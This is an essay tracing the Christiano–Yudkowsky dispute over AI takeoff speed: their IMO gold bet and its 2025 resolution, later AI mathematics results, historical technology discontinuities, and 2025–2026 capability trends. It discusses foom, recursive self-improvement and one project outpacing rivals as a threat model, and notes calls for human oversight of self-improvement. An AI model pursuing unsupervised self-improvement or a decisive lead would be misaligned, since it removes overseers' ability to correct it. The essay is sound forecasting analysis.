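The argument had started when Yudkowsky wrote that the sort of person who found Christiano's essay on takeoff convincing was the sort who had believed Hanson in 2008 and had then been surprised by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. Christiano found this condescending and probably wrong. He said that AlphaGo had not surprised him and that GPT-3 was much closer to what he expected than to what Yudkowsky did. But he refused to settle the matter in hindsight. Unless they stated predictions in advance, he said, they would have the same conversation in five years, each saying that events had favoured him. Yudkowsky replied that this applied to Christiano too, since he had not publicly predicted GPT-3 either.

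Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a prediction to disagree about, because Yudkowsky thought trends might continue or break and rarely gave any particular surprise a high probability. Christiano suggested collecting several events that Yudkowsky thought 20 percent likely and he himself thought 5 percent likely. If none of five such events happened, the evidence would favour Christiano by a factor of (0.95 / 0.80)⁵, or about 2.4. If exactly one happened, it would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of about 2.

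They found one such event in mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each, and a gold medal usually takes five full solutions, sometimes four. Some researchers had proposed building an AI that wins gold as a "grand challenge". Yudkowsky suspected that automated theorem proving lacked some ingredient comparable to AlphaGo's combination of neural networks and tree search, and that the field could advance quickly once someone found that ingredient. He said he would not be surprised at all by shocking headlines in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. Christiano put the chance of that at about 1 percent.

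The odds then moved over a few days in November 2021:

| Event | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2024 | 1%, then 2% | no figure |
| Gold by the end of 2025 | under 4% | at least 16% |
| Gold at an olympiad from 2022 to 2025, after Christiano checked past papers | 8% | at least 16% |
| Hardest problem solved at one of those olympiads | 4% | no figure |

Neither man based his number on much research. Metaculus users gave the grand challenge about an 8 percent chance of being met by 2025, and Yudkowsky doubled that. Christiano had competed in the olympiad in 2008 and at first relied on his memory of it. When he looked at ten recent olympiad papers, he found two years in which he could imagine a machine winning gold and four more in which it seemed tough but possible. He raised his estimate for gold because a program might get lucky with the choice of problems. He kept his estimate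 for the hardest problem at 4 percent, and he thought that problem was a better test.

Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. The AI had to exist before the contest it was judged on and work within the contest's time limits, but its developers did not have to publish it. The "hardest" problem was normally problem 6. Problem 3 replaced it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Christiano expected combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, to be hard for AI. By then Yudkowsky's estimate was a flat 16 percent.

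Several readers thought both men too pessimistic. One, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, said that in a year like 2015 a program could have scored 35 of 42 points largely by mechanical methods. Another put the chance of gold at 30 percent. On Manifold, a betting site that uses play money, early traders moved the estimated chance between 58 and 40 percent.

Christiano also wrote that if he lost, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. But he warned that the bet had little bearing on their deeper disagreement. Theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate, so a sudden advance there would not contradict his view that crowded fields progress smoothly. He had made a similar argument about Go after the result, but he made this one beforehand.

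### The 2025 olympiad

In 2024, DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 came close, solving four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. As Willison (2025) recounts, people first had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them. Under Christiano's rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The systems solved problem 6 but not problem 3.

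On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, the model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits and without tools or internet access. A participant in *openai claiming gold medal results*, a discussion opened by Jiang (2025), noted that three former medallists had given the proofs 35 points out of 42. Two days later Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had also solved five problems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls OpenAI's claim that it used only general-purpose techniques and no olympiad-specific model the most impressive thing about its result.

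Neither model solved problem 6, so the event to which Christiano had given 4 percent did not happen.

Traders then had to decide whether the gold counted. According to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a copy of the Manifold market, Christiano explained that the early exchange had mentioned the end of 2025, but the later terms, which he held to, required an AI built before the contest. The market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the outcome. In 2021, Yudkowsky had said that an early olympiad win would be a sign that the world was going his way, and that very rapid economic growth would be the corresponding sign for Christiano. One reader of the original post said that after so long they had lost track of which underlying views the bet was meant to test.

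The result surprised people who were well placed to foresee it. An OpenAI researcher, whose post Willison reproduces, wrote that many colleagues had not expected it. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei, who announced the result, recalled thinking in his first week at OpenAI that gold in 2025 was really unlikely.

The mathematics was less of a departure from earlier results. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that AlphaProof had already solved four problems the year before, and that the best general-purpose models could solve two of the six problems on the similar US olympiad. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five problems both companies solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder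 than anything any system had solved. With a slightly different set of problems, the same models might have missed gold or won it without showing any new ability. The advance that stands out is in generality and speed, since language models working from the original text solved more problems in hours than specialised systems had solved in days with human help.

### Working out the update

To see how much the gold medal should move an observer, compare the probabilities that the two men gave it:

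0.16 / 0.08 = 2

An observer who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. An observer who had trusted Christiano four times as much as Yudkowsky should still favour Christiano by two to one. Christiano had called this "1 bit" of credit, because a bit is a factor of two. If no AI had won gold, the factor would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour.

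The factor is small because both men thought gold unlikely. Yudkowsky put his chance of losing the bet at five in six. Someone who had used the lower Manifold price of 40 percent as their forecast would have gained a factor of 2.5 over Yudkowsky and 5 over Christiano, although prices on a new play-money market deserve little weight.

The factor of two also depends on Christiano having checked the past papers. Yudkowsky would have gained a factor of four against Christiano's earlier figure of 4 percent. Some readers thought even two was far too much, because both men had put little work into their numbers, which did not reflect their general models of AI. Christiano largely agreed and moved to a footnote his advice on reweighting the two of them.

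A side bet that Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed but never made would have helped Christiano. In 2021 he guessed that if an AI won gold, it would have only a 20 percent chance of solving all six problems. He suspected that Yudkowsky would say something closer to 50 percent, because Yudkowsky expected AI to jump past human level. If Yudkowsky had accepted 50 percent, the five-problem result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6, and cancelled most of Yudkowsky's gain. Christiano had also thought that if DeepMind or OpenAI tried seriously, an early result around bronze level might encourage a bigger effort later. The actual results, silver in 2024 and gold in 2025, were fairly close to that.

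So the bet provided some evidence about two people's judgement of olympiad problems, much less about takeoff, and almost none about how to interpret AlphaGo Zero or AlphaFold 2.

### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Willison quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who thought it was obvious that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not clearly in sight. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in mathematics. Litt pointed out that olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He said the obstacles might be overcome soon, but advised caution.

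Sixteen months later, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That autumn, an OpenAI system had already solved another famous problem, whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, in 88 hours.

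Patel (2026) traces the path to these results in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school contest, and in 2025 they won olympiad gold. In early 2026 they began solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though sceptics suspected that nobody had seriously tried these problems or that similar solutions were already in print. The Navier–Stokes result followed. Earlier in the year Patel, a podcaster, thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, largely because of how fast AI advanced in mathematics.

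Patel's sequence follows general-purpose language models, which did improve that sharply. It leaves out AlphaProof, which solved four olympiad problems in the same year that the models in the sequence could barely solve any. A record of the best mathematical AI of any kind would show an earlier and more gradual rise.

It is hard to tell from olympiad scores whether this was a jump or a steep trend. The best result rose from four problems out of six in 2024 to five in 2025, and the conditions changed at the same time. Like GDT_TS, the scale leaves little room to measure further improvement just as the systems become interesting.

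Measuring problems by the time a skilled person needs gives a longer scale. OpenAI's announcement lists four standard tests and how long each problem takes a top human: about 0.1 minutes for grade-school arithmetic, 1 minute for a set called MATH, 10 minutes for a US qualifying exam and 100 minutes for the olympiad. The OpenAI researcher whom Willison quotes wrote that laboratories were still using the grade-school test in 2024. The move from that test to the olympiad was three tenfold steps and took between 7 and 18 months. Three more steps would reach 100,000 minutes, roughly ten months of full-time work. Someone who extended this trend in July 2025 would have expected AI to handle research problems of that size between early 2026 and early 2027.

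That forecast would have looked reckless compared with Litt's, but it would have been much more accurate. The line is crude, though, and the true pace was probably slower, because OpenAI chose the four tests after the fact and companies often keep reporting a test after their models have largely mastered it. The Riemann hypothesis can't be placed on the line at all. People had worked on it for more than 160 years without success, so there is no human completion time to plot. The autumn results may lie above even this steep line, but nobody has a scale for measuring by how many years.

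The intermediate steps are evidence against a single leap. Silver-medal results came before gold-medal ones, and the disputed Erdős solutions came before Navier–Stokes, much as one would expect from Christiano's argument about slightly worse precursors. But the precursors gave little warning. The Erdős results and the Navier–Stokes solution came within the same year, and an observer who waited for each step to become undeniable would have had only months to react.

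Progress was also uneven across mathematics. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Litt made a similar point in *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), two months before the Riemann proof. He found some of the AI results impressive, including a solution to Erdős's unit distance problem, but thought the models were still weak at building theories and choosing what to study. Patel replies that the models solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

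Expectations had been far off. In 2021 the median Metaculus forecast for the olympiad grand challenge was 2039, fourteen years after the gold medals, though the requirement to publish the AI may have pushed that date later. Christiano has since changed his own estimates a great deal. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down.

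## Whether jumps in narrow domains carry over to general AI

Even if AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of its trend and AlphaFold 2 at least a few years ahead of its own, general AI might advance more steadily than Go programs or protein structure prediction. The history of other technologies shows how common such jumps have been, and language models now have a long enough record for comparison.

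### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts searched the history of ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies to find out how often discontinuities happen. Its researchers used their own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions to look for technologies that seemed likely to contain a jump, so the sample was not random. According to the magazine Discover, they offered between $50 and $500 for a strong example. Across 38 measures of progress in about 21 areas, they found 63 events that put at least one measure ten or more years ahead of its past trend.

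For most of these events, the earlier data were too sparse or erratic to establish a clear trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) judges that only ten events were clearly ahead of the earlier trend by a century or more of progress at the previous rate.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
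| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
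| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Working temperature | 140 |

Another five events were clear breaks of ten to 100 years. AlphaGo Zero's lead of roughly ten years would put it at the bottom of that group. The survey covered two measures of AI, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, and neither jumped by ten years. Even AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

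Several of the largest jumps happened on measures that few people were trying to improve. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. It failed after a month. The survey's 16 "product features", such as ship size or a gun's firing rate, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 measures.

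Thresholds explain some of the other jumps. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach at least about 7,000 knots early on to cross the Atlantic. The first missile to cross therefore had to be far faster than any aircraft, even if rockets had been improving gradually. Grace thinks someone following rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 measures had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those 15, such a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if the pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon.

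### The base rate

About a third of the measures in the survey (12 of 38) had at least one clear jump of a century or more. Because AI Impacts went looking for jumps, that figure is at best an upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an essay on LessWrong, tries to correct for this. It found apparent big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that a third of them would pass AI Impacts' tests. That gives 4 in 50, or 8 percent, which the essay says is probably still too high.

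Those figures cover a technology's whole recorded history. The yearly rate is much lower, at about 0.1 percent for each measure. But Grace also found that large, clear jumps accounted for 14 percent of the progress on an average measure. Both figures can be right because jumps can be rare but large. For example, if a score rises by one point a year for 860 years and then by 140 points all at once, the chance of a jump in any particular year is about 0.1 percent, but 14 percent of the points come from the jump.

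The 14 percent is arguably more relevant to takeoff. If AI becomes dangerous at some unknown level of ability, the important figure is the chance that the field passes that level in a jump, and a big jump is more likely to do so because it covers many levels at once. The true figure is probably lower than 14 percent because of how AI Impacts chose its cases. The estimate also applies to AI only if AI resembles an average technology, and Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether it does.

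### Innovations and industries

In his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano accepted that jumps happen but argued that they mostly happen to innovations that are still small. A new idea usually starts out crude, with few people working on it, and attracts money, engineers and competitors as it gets much better. By the time it can change the world, it has become an industry, and industries improve through many modest steps.

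Christiano thought deep learning was already well into this change. AlexNet had been a shock in 2012, but by 2021 a typical new idea improved performance about as much as a modest increase in model size. He expected AI to develop like computers, cars, solar panels or genome sequencing. Go had been a small field before DeepMind arrived, so a jump there was poor evidence of how an industry would develop.

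AI Impacts' data loosely fit this argument. Thirteen of the 16 product features had a discontinuity of at least ten years, compared with only two of the six measures of how well a product did its main job. Neither of those two discontinuities was a century or more. Six measures is a very small sample, though, and Grace lists as an open question whether progress is smoother when people put more effort into it. Hanson, who had argued that broad systems improve more evenly than narrow ones, called AlphaGo a lump in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, but one in line with 70 years of lumpy progress in computing.

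Christiano conceded that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI systems got better at improving AI the way AlphaZero got better at board games. But he expected AI to get better at AI research gradually, as it does at other tasks.

A simple model, which a reader of the discussion proposed, helps to show what is at stake. Let A be the quality of AI, h the speed at which people improve it, and r the contribution that AI makes to its own improvement for each unit of quality. Then

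dA/dt = h + rA

Suppose people add 10 points a year and r is 1 per year. When A reaches 10, AI contributes as much as people do, and total progress is 20 points a year. So when AI takes over most of the work, progress is only about twice as fast as with people alone. After that it grows exponentially, without a sudden jump. Christiano said this was the right kind of model, though he preferred versions that accelerate even more. He expected AI's efficiency to double about once a year while people did the research, about every six months once AI did most of it, and faster after that.

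Suppose instead that AI is no use for AI research until A reaches 100, when someone finds the missing idea and r goes from 0 to 1. Progress then jumps from 10 points a year to 110. The two cases differ only in whether AI becomes useful for research early or late, and the history of Go isn't enough to determine which.

### The Wright Flyer and the atomic bomb

Christiano asked for examples, other than nuclear weapons, of technologies with the sudden impact Yudkowsky expected from AI. Yudkowsky answered that he could just as easily point to the Wright Flyer, the first successful aeroplane. The Wright brothers had built prototypes, but none that flew 80 percent slower than the Flyer. Christiano replied that the Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and that by then aviation was turning into an industry.

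The records support both of them. Aviation improved like an industry, as Christiano said, but it still produced a jump in something people cared about. AI Impacts found only one discontinuity of more than ten years in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976, a jump in 1956 equal to 19 years of progress at the previous rate. But the speed of crossing the Atlantic jumped by centuries of progress in 1919, when a plane first crossed nonstop, about four times as fast as the best liners. The Flyer's top speed of 30 mph was already close to a liner's. If it could have crossed in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Planes lacked the range until 1919, so 16 years of steady improvement showed up in the Atlantic record all at once.

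The atomic bomb is a harder case for Christiano. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The Manhattan Project spent around $23 billion in 2018 dollars developing them, so the innovation was neither small nor neglected.

Christiano answered that the atomic bomb was at the outer limit of what he found plausible. The United States already accounted for about 35 percent of the world's spending on munitions, and he thought the bomb would have needed several more years and tens of billions more dollars to clearly improve destruction per dollar. AI Impacts likewise found no clear gain in cost-effectiveness, though it calls the evidence weak. Yudkowsky thought someone can always find a graph, such as destruction per dollar across the whole arms industry,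 on which even the bomb looks ordinary.

Christiano's measure is the right one if cost decides who wins a war, but a government that wanted to destroy a city with one plane cared about energy per weight. On that measure, heavy investment did not make progress smooth, because investment does so only where there are useful intermediate steps to invest in. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass, so there was no half-strength bomb to build and sell first.

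### Smooth totals

Yudkowsky also distrusted smooth graphs of whole economies. World output is the sum of an enormous number of activities, and most products pass through several stages. If one stage suddenly improves, the others still limit the total. He therefore expected output to stay near its trend until AI could bypass the rest of the economy.

In telecommunications, a broad measure hid a jump in a narrower one. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015 in bandwidth multiplied by distance, which measures how much information people can send and how far. Yet the 1858 telegraph put the speed of a short transatlantic message 2,085 years ahead of the previous trend.

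Averaging therefore can't guarantee that a broad measure will be smooth. It also fails when a measure counts only the best performer and a narrow technology overtakes all others, as rockets did with altitude. Grace notes that even if the old and new technologies are both improving steadily, the overall record will bend or jump when one passes the other. General AI could overtake human researchers in the same way.

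In his last reply, Yudkowsky said that general AI will be different. He said that if he expected it to be like coal or nuclear weapons, he would be no more worried about it than about them. Christiano accepted that this position was coherent, but wanted a prediction that could come true before the end of the world.

### What each side needs

Christiano's case depends on two premises: that heavy investment makes progress steady on the abilities that matter, and that AI becomes useful for AI research well before it can do that research alone. Historians of technology could test the first by comparing spending with the size of jumps across a random sample of technologies. AI companies can test the second now by measuring how much of the research their systems do.

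Yudkowsky's argument depends on a threshold below which AI contributes little to its own improvement and above which it contributes a great deal. Foom also requires one project to cross that threshold while its rivals are still well short of it. Past trends are a poor test of this, because Yudkowsky expects progress to look fairly gradual until the threshold. Evidence that weaker systems already speed up AI research would count against him, but it would not rule out a threshold further ahead.

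In late 2021 Christiano gave about a 10 percent chance, or much more if someone made a serious effort, that within five years a larger model using known techniques would be clearly on track to improve itself, though slowly and with the judgement of "a dumb kid". He thought Yudkowsky would consider this unlikely without some missing ingredient. Those five years have now passed. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid self-improvement without human oversight, and discusses limits that might help. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

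That looks more like the gradual approach Christiano described than a sudden start, but it has come faster than he expected. In the same exchange, he predicted that AI would remain below human level at reasoning tasks such as theorem proving for the next five years, and the mathematical results of 2026 went far beyond that.

### General-purpose models

Language models are the closest thing to a direct test of whether such jumps carry over to general AI, since they do many kinds of work and attract enormous investment. Kokotajlo thought Yudkowsky's points about AlphaGo Zero also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, but estimated GPT-3's lead at only a year or two.

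METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks general AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's early 2026 update, reports that horizons doubled about every 3.5 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year, for models released in 2024 and 2025.

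At the faster rate, models progress as much in one year as they did in two at the old rate. After two years, they are two years ahead of the old trend, with horizons about 11 times as long as they would have been on it, even if no single model jumped. AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is not much use at this speed, because ten years of progress at the original rate would be about 17 doublings, a factor of more than 100,000. A model that arrived one year early would have a horizon more than three times as long as expected.

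Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a similar change in four measures. Progress had sped up on three of them, and two straight lines usually fitted the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves fitted individual measures nearly as well, so the jump is less certain than the acceleration.

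The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can train models by trial and error. Go had the same advantage. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data. So the kind of training that worked in Go has carried over to general-purpose models, but perhaps mainly for tasks where a computer can easily check the results.

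The earlier stage of training, in which models learn to predict text, looks more like the industry Christiano describes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency doubled about every 13 months, close to Christiano's estimate of once a year. But the models were small, the tests were fairly easy, and the experiment could not include any laboratory's secret methods.

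### OpenAI's falling loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released data that seem to show a much sharper change. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of its models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and N is the number of pieces. A lower loss L is better. Perplexity is e^L, so loss is also called log-perplexity.

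In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.156 means the model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability about 17 percent higher, compared with about 2 percent a year at the old rate.

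Six months at the new rate equal about three and a half years at the old one, which would put OpenAI three years ahead of its trend. But as with protein structures, that lead depends on whether a period with almost no improvement counts as the trend. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training.

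gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was mostly catching up. It had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended the drought as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then quickly train larger models with computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. Someone who wanted to check whether OpenAI had merely returned to an older trend would need data from before GPT-3.5, which the series does not include.

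The bend could also be partly an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into pieces, and Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph comes from the measurement. The author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Kaplan has since published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, but loss levels are hard to compare between companies because they use different data and divide text differently.

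Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training by trial and error. Lorica compares GPT-4o with o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, so one of the largest recent gains in ability hardly shows in the loss data. The reverse seems to have happened in 2026, when loss showed a break but two broad capability indexes did not, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

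After the data came out, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. He had made the same complaint about smooth curves in 2021.

### Faster progress and longer leads

Foom requires one project to leave the others behind. Even a real sevenfold acceleration would not in itself be foom, because progress could speed up that much whether one company or all of them were responsible.

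A record of the best model at each date can make one company's acceleration look like the whole industry's, because it follows whichever company is leading. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread still running in late 2026, separates Epoch AI's capability index by company. The best models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 because OpenAI's models accelerated. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, then caught up and took the lead. Each company sped up once, but the industry as a whole did not speed up twice. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the overall pace since reasoning models arrived at 14 points a year.

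The cause of Anthropic's acceleration matters a great deal for takeoff. Many people attribute it to AI agents that help write the company's code, which would make it an early sign of AI speeding up AI research. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI did, in which case the acceleration is an ordinary example of one company catching up with another.

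A speedup in one company's progress is weak evidence of how far ahead it will stay, because that depends mainly on how quickly rivals can copy the method behind it. In a made-up example, two companies both have a score of 100 and gain 10 points a year. One finds a method that doubles its pace, and a year later it is ahead by 120 to 110. If its rival never learns the method, it needs another year to reach 120, and the gap keeps growing. If the rival adopts the method at that point, it reaches 120 in six months and stays six months behind.

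Competitors have so far copied leading models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched it that December, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*. OpenAI was easier to catch because it was focusing on making its models cheaper and faster rather than smarter. It had also released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 in January 2025, and presumably cost a fraction as much to develop, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. These leads of four to seven months are shorter than GPT-3's, and much shorter than the lead a project would need to outgrow the rest of the world at the present pace.

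A lead measured in time is easier to trust than the size of a jump. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has equal units, so a step from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as a step from 140 to 150. A curve that bends on one scale might be straight on another, but stretching or squeezing the scale does not change the date on which a rival reaches the leader's old score.

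Short leads are less reassuring if progress speeds up. When time horizons double every seven months, a company with a seven-month lead has models with twice its rivals' horizon. The same lead means four times the horizon if the doubling time is 3.5 months, and would mean 128 times if it ever fell to one month. Comparisons of released models can also miss part of a lead. OpenAI's loss data include an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2 that competitors could not test.
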